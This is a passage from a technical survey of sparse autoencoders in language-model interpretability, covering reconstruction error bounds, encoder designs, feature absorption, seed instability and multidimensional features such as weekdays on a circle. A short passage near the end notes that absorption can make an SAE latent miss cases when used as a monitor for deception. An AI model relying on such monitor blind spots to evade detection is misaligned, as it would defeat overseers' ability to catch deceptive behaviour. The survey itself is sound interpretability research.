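The second row has no activation error, but its values for the three features are wrong by 0.75, 1.25 and 1. An encoder produces these values if it uses the read-off vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) from the first section and leaves latent 3 off. The third row's squared activation error is only 2% of the activation vector's squared length, but the row shows the one inactive feature as active and both active features as inactive.

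The sparsity penalty makes the problem worse. With λ = 0.1, the loss on this input is highest for the true values, at 0.2, compared with 0.15 for the second row and 0.18 for the third. Penalising the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values would not favour the true values either, since they use two latents, the second row also uses two, and the third uses only one.

Errors in the latent values can cancel in this way whenever there are more decoder vectors than dimensions, because some combination of the vectors then adds up to zero. Sparsity can prevent the cancellation, but only under further conditions. Suppose that the decoder vectors are the true feature vectors, all of length 1, that at most k features and k latents are active, and that no two vectors overlap by more than μ. The list of errors in the latent values then has at most 2k non-zero entries, and its length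 is at most

‖a − â‖ / √(1 − (2k − 1)μ)

provided that the expression under the root is positive. With k = 10 and μ = 0.02, the feature error is at most 1.27 times the activation error. In the example, k is 2 and μ is 0.8, so the bound does not apply.

Compressed sensing uses a similar argument to guarantee recovery from noisy measurements, but it assumes the vectors are known in advance, and nobody knows the true feature vectors of a language model. The overlaps between feature vectors may also be too large for the guarantee to hold, since Bricken and colleagues found many clusters of latents with similar decoder vectors.

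Accurate feature values do not guarantee a small activation error either. A large residual orthogonal to every read-off vector does not affect the feature values, but an SAE that reconstructs only those features will leave it out.

### Every latent is readable by construction

Every set of latents in a ReLU SAE satisfies the definition of ReLU-linear representation at any tolerance. The SAE calculates each latent's value by applying a ReLU to a linear reading of the activation vector, and the same calculation recovers that value with no error on any input. This holds even if we choose the encoder vectors at random, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a latent is a feature of the network.

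A latent need not be ε-linearly represented, because the linear reading before the ReLU can be far below zero when the latent is inactive. Even if a latent were ε-linearly represented, that would not show that the network uses its value, as with the random layers described earlier. Shi and colleagues therefore call what an SAE learns a "latent", and treat whether it is a feature of the network as something to establish.

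Interpretable latents are not conclusive evidence either. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their language model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token (a word or part of a word), and they had a higher median score on an automated interpretability test than latents from the trained model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

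A latent's effects on the model's output are better evidence, because the SAE's training does not use them. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responded to Arabic script. When they removed its contribution from the layer, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

### How small the error has been

Researchers usually report three numbers for an SAE. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activation vectors. It equals 1 − R², where R² measures the reconstruction of the whole activation vector, not of one feature. The second is the average number of active latents, often written L0. The third is the rise in the model's loss when researchers replace the layer's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions.

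Researchers sometimes express the rise in loss as a fraction of the rise caused by removing the layer. On this scale, Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The researchers considered such percentages overestimates, because a model with the layer removed is an especially poor baseline.

Vompa more recently compared SAEs on the language model Qwen3-4B and the image model CLIP. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and at most 32 were active on any input. Two of the three encoders in the table work in several steps, which the last part of this section explains.

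| Encoder | Qwen3-4B, variance unexplained | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss | CLIP, variance unexplained | CLIP, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (one step) | 0.11% | 0.100 | 30.0% | 0.056 |
| Iterative thresholding (16 rounds) | 0.12% | 0.132 | 24.2% | 0.026 |
| Matching pursuit (32 steps) | 0.10% | 0.041 | 23.8% | 0.020 |

The original losses were 1.98 for Qwen3-4B and 1.70 for CLIP. For the language model, a rise of 0.100 in loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about 9.5%, which is a noticeable drop for a reconstruction that explains 99.89% of the variance. Matching pursuit reduced the unexplained variance only from 0.11% to 0.10%, but it cut the rise in loss by more than half.

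A few very large values may explain much of this. Vompa found extreme outliers among the latent values for Qwen3-4B. If a handful of directions accounted for 99% of the variance and an SAE reconstructed them perfectly, an unexplained fraction of 0.11% would be 11% of the remaining variance. An unexplained fraction of 0.1% in one model may therefore be worse than 5% in another.

Squared error can also lead an SAE to use latents on parts of the activation vector that have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An end-to-end SAE with an additional reconstruction loss for later layers had only two such latents.

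Researchers have not agreed on a tolerance for any of these measures. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used 20% unexplained variance as the limit for good reconstruction in one experiment and 5% in another. None of the three measures tests whether latents match features, so researchers have added other tests. The evaluations in *SAEBench* (2025) include sparse probing, automated interpretation and the removal of specific knowledge from a model.

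### Why encoder and decoder vectors differ

Cunningham and colleagues used the same vector to read and write each latent because they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same or very similar. Sharing the weights also halved the memory needed and made clear which vector to interpret. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output), but it sometimes did on the outputs of other sublayers.

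Bricken and colleagues let each latent's encoder and decoder vectors differ, and found that training separated them. For example, three latents responded to different kinds of base64 text, which encodes data as letters and digits. These latents had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart, which helped distinguish the three. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported that in a replication on another small model, the median cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5.

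This is the difference between read-off vectors and feature vectors from the first section. If two decoder vectors are 30 degrees apart, the encoder vector for one latent must be at right angles to the other latent's decoder vector to avoid interference. In the plane of the two decoder vectors, that encoder vector is 60 degrees from its own decoder vector, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

At that angle, the encoder vector must have length 2 for its dot product with its decoder vector to equal 1, so it also doubles any residual in the encoder's direction.

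### What each type of SAE assumes about geometry

An SAE can give a feature its own latent only if some latent can be active exactly when the feature is present. Hindupur and colleagues worked out which sets of activation vectors can switch on a latent in each type of SAE, and therefore which arrangement of features each type suits.

| Type of SAE | Activation vectors that switch a latent on | Arrangement it suits |
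|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | Everything on one side of a hyperplane | Each feature is linearly separable from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges that spread out from a point | Features differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | A region around a learned point | Features are separated by distance |

The TopK regions are more flexible because whether a latent is active depends on the values of the other latents. A latent with a high value is still inactive if k others have higher values, so no single threshold determines whether it is active. But k is the same for every input, however complicated.

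Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to avoid both restrictions. It measures the distance from the activation vector to a learned point for each latent. Only the latents with the closest points get non-zero values, which always add up to 1, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE's reconstructions are therefore limited in a way that those of other SAEs are not. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. Reconstructions can extend indefinitely within a cone in the first group, but stay inside a bounded shape in the second.

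To test these predictions, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, some close to the origin and others farther out. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest but not an inner one. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in a cluster and on no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for the outer cluster and no more than 0.5 for the inner one. TopK's scores were similar for both clusters and somewhat low, while SpaDE scored 1 on both.

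A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied in. The other types of autoencoder used more latents for clusters that varied in more dimensions.

SpaDE also had the most specific latents on activation vectors from DINOv2, an image model, with perfect F1 scores for four of ten image classes. But these experiments all used mutually exclusive categories, while in the additive model several features are active at once. The experiments show what happens when an SAE doesn't suit the data, but they don't measure how often features in language models have such shapes. SpaDE's latents can also become so specialised that they cover only part of a category.

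### Encoders that take more than one step

All the SAEs above read every latent from the original activation vector at once. An alternative is to read the clearest latent first, subtract its contribution and then look at what is left. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around matching pursuit, an older algorithm that works in this way:

1. Subtract the constant c from the activation vector and call the result the remainder.
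2. Take the dot product of the remainder with every decoder vector and select the latent with the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the latent's value, and subtract the same multiple of its decoder vector from the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the layer with three features, suppose feature 1 has value 10 and feature 3 has value 1, so the activation vector is (10, 1). If each decoder vector is also its latent's encoder vector, the readings are 10, 6.8 and 1. A TopK encoder with k = 2 then selects latents 1 and 2, because interference from feature 1 raises latent 2's reading above latent 3's. Matching pursuit selects latent 1 and subtracts 10φ_1, which leaves (0, 1). The readings are now 0, 0.8 and 1, so it selects latent 3 with value 1 and recovers both features exactly.

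Tilting the encoder vectors would help a one-step encoder in some cases like this, but matching pursuit has the advantage of adapting its correction to the input. Each reading is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on which latents the algorithm has already selected, so no single linear map gives the same readings on every input.

However, matching pursuit never rechecks an earlier choice against the alternatives. When features 1 and 3 both have value 1, the first readings for (1, 1) are 1, 1.4 and 1. The algorithm selects latent 2, which is actually inactive, and then selects latent 1 with a value of only 0.16. Matching pursuit therefore works best when a few values are much larger than the rest.

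Costa and colleagues trained their SAE on four image models and found that it explained more variance than other types with the same number of active latents. Additional steps never increased its error, whereas a TopK SAE could get worse when allowed more latents than it had used in training. The decoder vectors of Costa and colleagues' SAE overlapped more than those of other SAEs, but the ones it selected together for an input overlapped less.

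Costa and colleagues regard the better reconstruction of their matching pursuit SAE as only indirect evidence that it finds features other SAEs miss, since a lower activation error does not identify features. Their result on CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space, is more specific. Standard SAEs learned latents that mostly responded to images alone or to captions alone, while the matching pursuit SAE learned many that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the early steps of matching pursuit remove what is specific to images or to text, so that later steps can capture what the two share.

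Vompa's alternative, IHT-SAE, uses iterative hard thresholding, which revises all the latent values together. It starts with the output of a TopK encoder, reconstructs the activation vector and takes the dot product of the remaining error with each latent's decoder vector. It then adjusts each latent value in proportion to its dot product, keeps the k largest values, sets any negative ones to zero and repeats. Unlike matching pursuit, it can drop a latent that it selected earlier, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on how many latents are active.

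Which method works better depends on the model. In the table above, both methods reduced the unexplained variance for CLIP from 30% to about 24%. For Qwen3-4B, 16 rounds of iterative thresholding raised the loss increase from 0.100 to 0.132, while matching pursuit, with about the same computation, lowered it to 0.041. Vompa attributes the difference to outliers in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract before they distort the smaller values. In CLIP, the latent values were more even.

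Bricken and colleagues considered iterative methods in 2023 but rejected them, partly because they might be "too strong". An encoder that solves a hard recovery problem could find features that the network itself cannot recover. They preferred a one-step encoder because it resembles a layer of the network and should have similar power to recover features. Shi and colleagues note that later work repeated this argument but did not test it.

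Vompa responds that a language model has many layers, and cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out iterative sparse recovery. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. A one-step encoder may miss features that a model uses if the model refines its readings over several layers. Otherwise, an iterative encoder may list features that no later layer can read.

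## Why the definitions do not fix a unique list of features

Suppose a layer represents two features, each with an error below ε, and the two never occur together, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is in German". At most one of them is ever present, so their union, "the text is in French or German", has the value f_1 + f_2. Adding the two read-off vectors gives a reading of the union, and at worst the two errors add up:

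|(r_1 + r_2) · a(x) − (f_1(x) + f_2(x))| < 2ε

The layer therefore represents the union too, at twice the tolerance. If it represents a hundred mutually exclusive features to within 0.01, it also represents all 4,950 unions of two to within 0.02 and all 161,700 unions of three to within 0.03. Similarly, since every bird is an animal, subtracting the reading for "bird" from the reading for "animal" gives "animal other than a bird" to within 2ε.

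A fixed tolerance does not keep these combinations out, because features read to within half the tolerance still produce unions that pass. Nor can we dismiss a union as something derived from simpler features, since "German" is equally "French or German" minus "French". The additive model is no more selective. If φ_A and φ_B are the feature vectors for "animal" and "bird", then

f_A φ_A + f_B φ_B = (f_A − f_B) φ_A + f_B (φ_A + φ_B)

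The left side uses the features "animal" and "bird", and the right side uses "animal other than a bird" and "bird". Both give the same activation vector on every input. The width bounds above are about how long a list of features can be, but the number of features a particular layer represents is undefined until we add a condition for preferring some lists over others.

### Sparsity and description length

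Sparse autoencoders favour lists with few active features. An input about a bird has two active features on the list "animal, bird" but only one on the list "animal other than a bird, bird", so sparsity favours the second.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) shows that the preference for sparser lists has no natural stopping point. We can replace any two features A and B with the three features "A only", "B only" and "both". The new list reconstructs the same activation vectors, and it has fewer active features on average if A and B ever occur together. At the extreme, the sparsest list has a separate feature for every distinct input.

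Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the list with the shortest description instead. They count the bits needed to send the feature values, given a decoder that rebuilds the activation vectors to within a tolerance ε. With n latents, an input that activates L of them takes at most about L(B + log₂ n) bits, where B is the number of bits per value. For GPT-2, a small language model with 768 dimensions, they use B = 7. An SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, then needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activation vector. A list with one latent for every possible 128-token text would need about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, which comes from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.) The comparison is somewhat biased towards the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance.

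Description length does not always favour splitting. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs and we encode each feature separately.

| How often A and B occur together | Active features, two-feature list | Active features, three-feature list | Bits, two-feature list | Bits, three-feature list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

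The three-feature list becomes shorter once the two features occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, because "both" is then common enough to justify its own feature.

Which list has the shortest description also depends on the code. If animals appear on 10% of inputs and birds on 2%, encoding "animal" and "bird" separately takes 0.610 bits per input, while encoding "animal other than a bird" and "bird" separately takes 0.544. But a code that records whether there is a bird only when an animal is present needs just 0.541 bits for "animal" and "bird", which makes that list the shorter one. Description length therefore selects a list only once the code, the tolerance and the collection of inputs are fixed. It can still give sensible results. Among SAEs with equal error on images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that the one with the shortest description learned pen strokes,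 while sparser SAEs learned nearly whole digits and denser ones learned small fragments.

### Independence, use and larger networks

Requiring statistical independence answers the closure argument better. If the features are binary and every pair occurs in all four combinations, adding and subtracting them yields no new binary feature except the absence of a listed feature. Independence would also prevent some unhelpful splits. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Sparsity favours nine latents such as "blue square" over six for the individual colours and shapes, even if colour and shape are independent.

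Red, green and blue exclude one another, so they are not independent. Many concepts in language also exclude or imply others. For example, "French" excludes "German", and "bird" implies "animal". For such concepts, a list of independent features may not exist.

Another option is to count only features that the network uses. A later neuron that responds equally to French and German text uses the union of the two features. If nothing in the network treats the two languages alike, the union is not counted. However, different parts of the network may use different sets of features. If one neuron responds to "animal" and another to "animal other than a bird", both features count. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) applied this idea by training SAEs to preserve the model's output. Shi and colleagues reported that SAEs trained on the output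 alone still learned different features from different random starting points.

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and preferred the one that defines it as a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. This definition would fix a unique list of features if the neurons of ever larger networks converged on one, but nobody has shown that they do. A large network has enough neurons to represent "animal", "bird" and "animal other than a bird" separately. Random starting weights can also leave several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons to separate them. Elhage and colleagues warned against settling on a definition too early.

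### When activations determine the feature vectors

Identifiability theory is the study of when activation vectors alone determine the feature vectors, up to order, sign and scale. These three exceptions are harmless because the numbering of features is arbitrary, and doubling a feature vector while halving the feature's values, or reversing the sign of both, does not change the activation vectors.

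*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains a classical condition that guarantees unique feature values when the feature vectors are known. The condition uses the spark of a set of vectors, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2k, no activation vector can be written in two ways with at most k active features each, because subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2k vectors. The three vectors in a plane from the first section have a spark of 3, so the feature values are unique if at most one feature is active, but not if two can be.

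If the feature vectors are unknown, it also matters which features occur together. When "bird" never occurs without "animal", any number c gives

f_A φ_A + f_B φ_B = (f_A − c f_B) φ_A + f_B (φ_B + c φ_A)

The right side never has more active features than the left, so neither the activation vectors nor sparsity can show that the vector for "bird" is φ_B rather than φ_B + cφ_A.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, state conditions that rule this out. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same decoder vectors and latent values, up to order and sign. They prove that this holds under four conditions:

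- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input accurately.
- The decoder vectors active on any two inputs are, taken together, close to orthogonal.
- Latent values vary over a continuous range.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, so that none appears only alongside a particular other latent.

A reproducible dictionary does not guarantee that the same latents activate, because for some dictionaries a second encoder can provably match the first one's accuracy while activating different latents.

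The conditions on accuracy and on combinations are doubtful for language models. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues report squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 for activation vectors of length 1, while the theorem guarantees full agreement only as the error approaches zero. "Animal" and "bird" violate the condition on combinations, but "animal other than a bird" and "bird" satisfy it, so two SAEs could agree on the second pair even if the network uses "animal". Agreement between SAEs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true features.

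Theorems about recovering the true features need strong assumptions too. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a result that allows for splitting and does not require knowing the number of features in advance, but it assumes that features have non-negative values, seldom occur together and have well-separated directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery as features become so rare that at most one is active at a time. The proof also assumes that no two feature vectors have a positive dot product, which limits the number of features to 2d in d dimensions.

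### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This split follows a real distinction, but splits that follow none can also lower the SAE's loss. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from just two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

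Chanin and colleagues identified a less visible problem, which they call feature absorption. They trained an SAE with four latents on data from four features with orthogonal vectors. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 was present, just as "bird" applies only when "animal" does. The latent for feature 0 now stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder vector for feature 1's latent became the sum of both feature vectors.

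This is the rewriting above with c = 1, and it lowers the sparsity penalty. With orthogonal feature vectors of length 1, two separate latents have values that add up to 2 when both features are present. A single latent whose decoder vector has length 1 and points along the sum of the two feature vectors needs a value of √2, or about 1.41, for the same perfect reconstruction.

The same thing happens in language models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It stayed off for "short", and a latent for that word came on instead. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. The effect vanished once they removed a linear probe's direction for an initial "S" from that latent. These interventions showed that the model used "starts with S" on a token where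 the SAE did not list it as active.

Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35 on this spelling task, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. These figures depend on hand-chosen thresholds and cover only first letters. The method also does not work in later layers, where the letter information has moved to another token. Using a smaller SAE reduces absorption but increases another error, which later work by Chanin and colleagues calls hedging. An SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by merging correlated features.

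### Latents in SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete list of indivisible parts. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing information.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768 latents. Two latents counted as a close match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so its list of features was incomplete.

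A second SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large one to test whether the large SAE's latents were indivisible. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them per decoder vector. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, fame and Germany. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

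The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, leaving much of each latent unexplained by the shared parts. Shi and colleagues add that the test used no activations or interventions. The test shows that the latents can be decomposed, but not that GPT-2 builds "Einstein" from those parts.

### Latents from different random seeds

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

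SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for a layer of Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another would find. Agreement rose with longer training and fell when SAEs had more latents or more of them were active at once. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Shi and colleagues cite a figure of 94% from Leask and colleagues, who compared two much smaller SAEs and matched decoder vectors alone. These differences help to explain the higher figure.

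Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared across runs. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder vector whose cosine with the latent's own was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

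| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

More training did not remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, although the test removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency.

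Together, the unstable latents covered a similar region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the latents take different directions within a shared subspace in each run, and they reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of their 100 features had unrestricted vectors, and the latents for these reappeared in nearly every run. The other 20 had vectors in a single plane, and their latents reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, which is so large that agreement on it is weak evidence about individual features.

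### Attempts to make the list reproducible

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But pooling cannot correct an error that occurs in every run. If absorption lowers the loss, for example, the absorbed latents will be among the most reproducible.

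Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to fit their theorem. They allowed negative latent values, penalised overlap between decoder vectors that are active together, and used a five-step encoder. On artificial data with random feature vectors, two runs then agreed almost perfectly on which latents were active. The number of latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either, was 0.997. A TopK SAE scored 0.113, partly because it could not represent the data's negative feature values with a single latent.

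On Pythia-160M, allowing negative values raised the overlap from 0.398 to 0.631, so about 31 of the 40 active latents matched instead of 23. Adding the overlap penalty lowered it to 0.526, and adding the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.375, even though that version had the smallest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of training the encoder.

Other methods restrict the dictionary in advance. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* puts the latents in a fixed order during training, so that runs cannot differ by an arbitrary rearrangement. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder vector from averages of data points, and they were very stable in early tests. Brzozowski and Chung (2026, cited by Shi and colleagues) traced this stability to identical starting weights. In their experiments, the restriction gave no advantage when the starting weights were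 independent.

### What a non-unique list is good for

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The results on Pythia-160M support both views. The four designs that Nelson and colleagues compared differed widely in reproducibility, but all four detected concepts chosen in advance with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909.

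A non-unique list of features works well when researchers can check each result without relying on the list. They can use latents to suggest hypotheses about a model and then test them by intervention, or steer the model with a latent and measure how its behaviour changes. They can also use a latent to detect a known concept if labelled examples show how often the latent misses it. Without that check, a latent is risky as a monitor for something like deception, because absorption may make it miss particular cases while it appears to work on the rest.

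Some tasks, however, require a complete list. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie. One run's list cannot support such a guarantee when another run produces interpretable latents missing from that list.

Explaining a model's mechanism falls in between. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. That is too strong if the SAEs' feature lists are related like "animal, bird" and "animal other than a bird, bird", because both lists then describe the activation vectors exactly. To choose between them, we have to find out which of these features the later layers read.

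## Features that need more than one direction

Every list of features so far has given each feature a single direction, but some properties need more than one. The days of the week form a cycle, and a network that stored them along a line would have to put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, even though they are adjacent. Some language models place the days on a circle instead, which takes two directions. Whether a circle counts as a linear representation depends on what "linear" is meant to rule out.

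### What "linear" rules out

Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if features correspond to directions. Chris Olah, one of the authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He dropped the claim about dimension and kept two properties:

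- **Composition as addition.** When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their contributions.
- **Intensity as scaling.** A stronger feature makes the same contribution, multiplied by a larger number.

A layer would break the addition rule if "tennis" added one vector in English text and an unrelated one in French text. It would break the scaling rule if doubling the vector for "warm" produced the vector for "loud".

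Both rules allow a feature to have more than one dimension. The feature can point in different directions for different values, as long as each value's direction stays the same as the feature grows stronger. For example, if the days of the week are arranged in a circle, each point on the circle lies on its own ray from zero (or from a fixed offset), so changing the day requires changing the angle.

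Olah considered a third requirement, that features be "almost linearly readable", meaning that a linear function recovers a feature's intensity up to some noise. For well-separated one-dimensional features, this follows from the other two requirements. He was unsure how to formalise it for other features, or whether it belonged in the definition.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished two hypotheses. The weak one is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong one is that they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Smith thought the evidence supported the weak hypothesis but considered the strong one speculative, because finding many linear features reveals little about the rest. A plan to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features depends on the strong hypothesis.

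### When a feature is irreducible

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, extended the additive model to features with several dimensions. The value of feature i is now a list of d_i numbers, and a matrix V_i with d rows and d_i columns writes it into the activation vector:

a(x) = Σ_i V_i f_i(x)

Each feature has its own subspace, and the subspaces must be nearly orthogonal. Two subspaces are δ-orthogonal if |u · w| ≤ δ for every unit vector u in one and every unit vector w in the other. If no feature has more than D dimensions, a d-dimensional layer can hold at least about (1/D) exp(Cdδ²/D²) pairwise δ-orthogonal subspaces, where C is a constant. This number grows exponentially with d, but the exponent for planes (D = 2) is a quarter of the exponent for single directions. Engels and colleagues prove a far higher upper bound,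 so the true capacity is uncertain.

Without another condition, one could join any two features and call the result a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore require features to be irreducible. Take a feature's values on the inputs where it is active, rotate and shift them, and split the coordinates into two parts, g and h. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and split does either of the following:

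- It makes g and h statistically independent, so that p(g, h) = p(g)p(h). Latitude and longitude are the paper's example.
- It divides the values into two groups that do not overlap, with h = 0 throughout one of them. An example is "breed of dog", if each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time.

Real activations seldom meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between g and h over all rotations, meaning the number of bits that one part reveals about the other. (It has nothing to do with linear separability.) The *ε-mixture index* is the largest fraction of values that fit inside a thin slab:

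M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P(|v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²])

Here ε sets the slab's thickness, not a limit on read-off error. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, but neither index has a fixed cut-off. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

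Suppose a layer represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. We can describe this with seven binary features, such as "it is Monday". If we read off each feature by taking the dot product with that day's vector, the result is 1 for that day, 0.62 for its two neighbours, and −0.22 or −0.90 for the others. Any cut-off between 0.62 and 1 separates that day from the other six, so all seven features are linearly separable.

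A ReLU decoder does even better. It multiplies the reading by 2.66, subtracts 1.66 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 for the correct day and 0 for the rest. By this standard the layer holds seven features in two dimensions, a packing degree of 3.5, but the result does not show that the features form a cycle.

The problem does appear under definitions that require a linear function to estimate each feature's value. The best linear estimate for Monday is about 0.60 on Mondays and ranges from −0.40 to 0.40 on other days, so its largest error is 0.40. The seven features are therefore ε-linearly represented for ε = 0.45 but not for ε = 0.25. The best linear R² is only 1/3.

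A layer can reduce these errors by using more dimensions. For example, it could add a second circle that the days go round twice a week, and a third that they go round three times a week.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Linearly separable | Smallest maximum error | Best linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 2 | Yes | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| Two circles | 4 | Yes | 0.22 | 2/3 |
| Three circles | 6 | Yes | 0 | 1 |

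Neighbouring points on a curve have nearly parallel vectors. Olah anticipated that a network that has to distinguish them may bend the curve through extra dimensions. Researchers who plot the two dimensions with the most variance and dismiss the rest as noise may discard the information that separates neighbouring points.

The numbers in the table don't depend on the order of the days, so swapping Monday and Thursday would leave them unchanged. We can therefore use the errors to detect crowding but not the cycle. To test for the cycle, we have to specify it in advance. The condition proposed by Lee and colleagues allows a feature's value to be a list of numbers, so the target can be each day's calendar position, (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)) for day j. A linear function recovers these positions exactly when the days are in order on the circle, but not after the swap.

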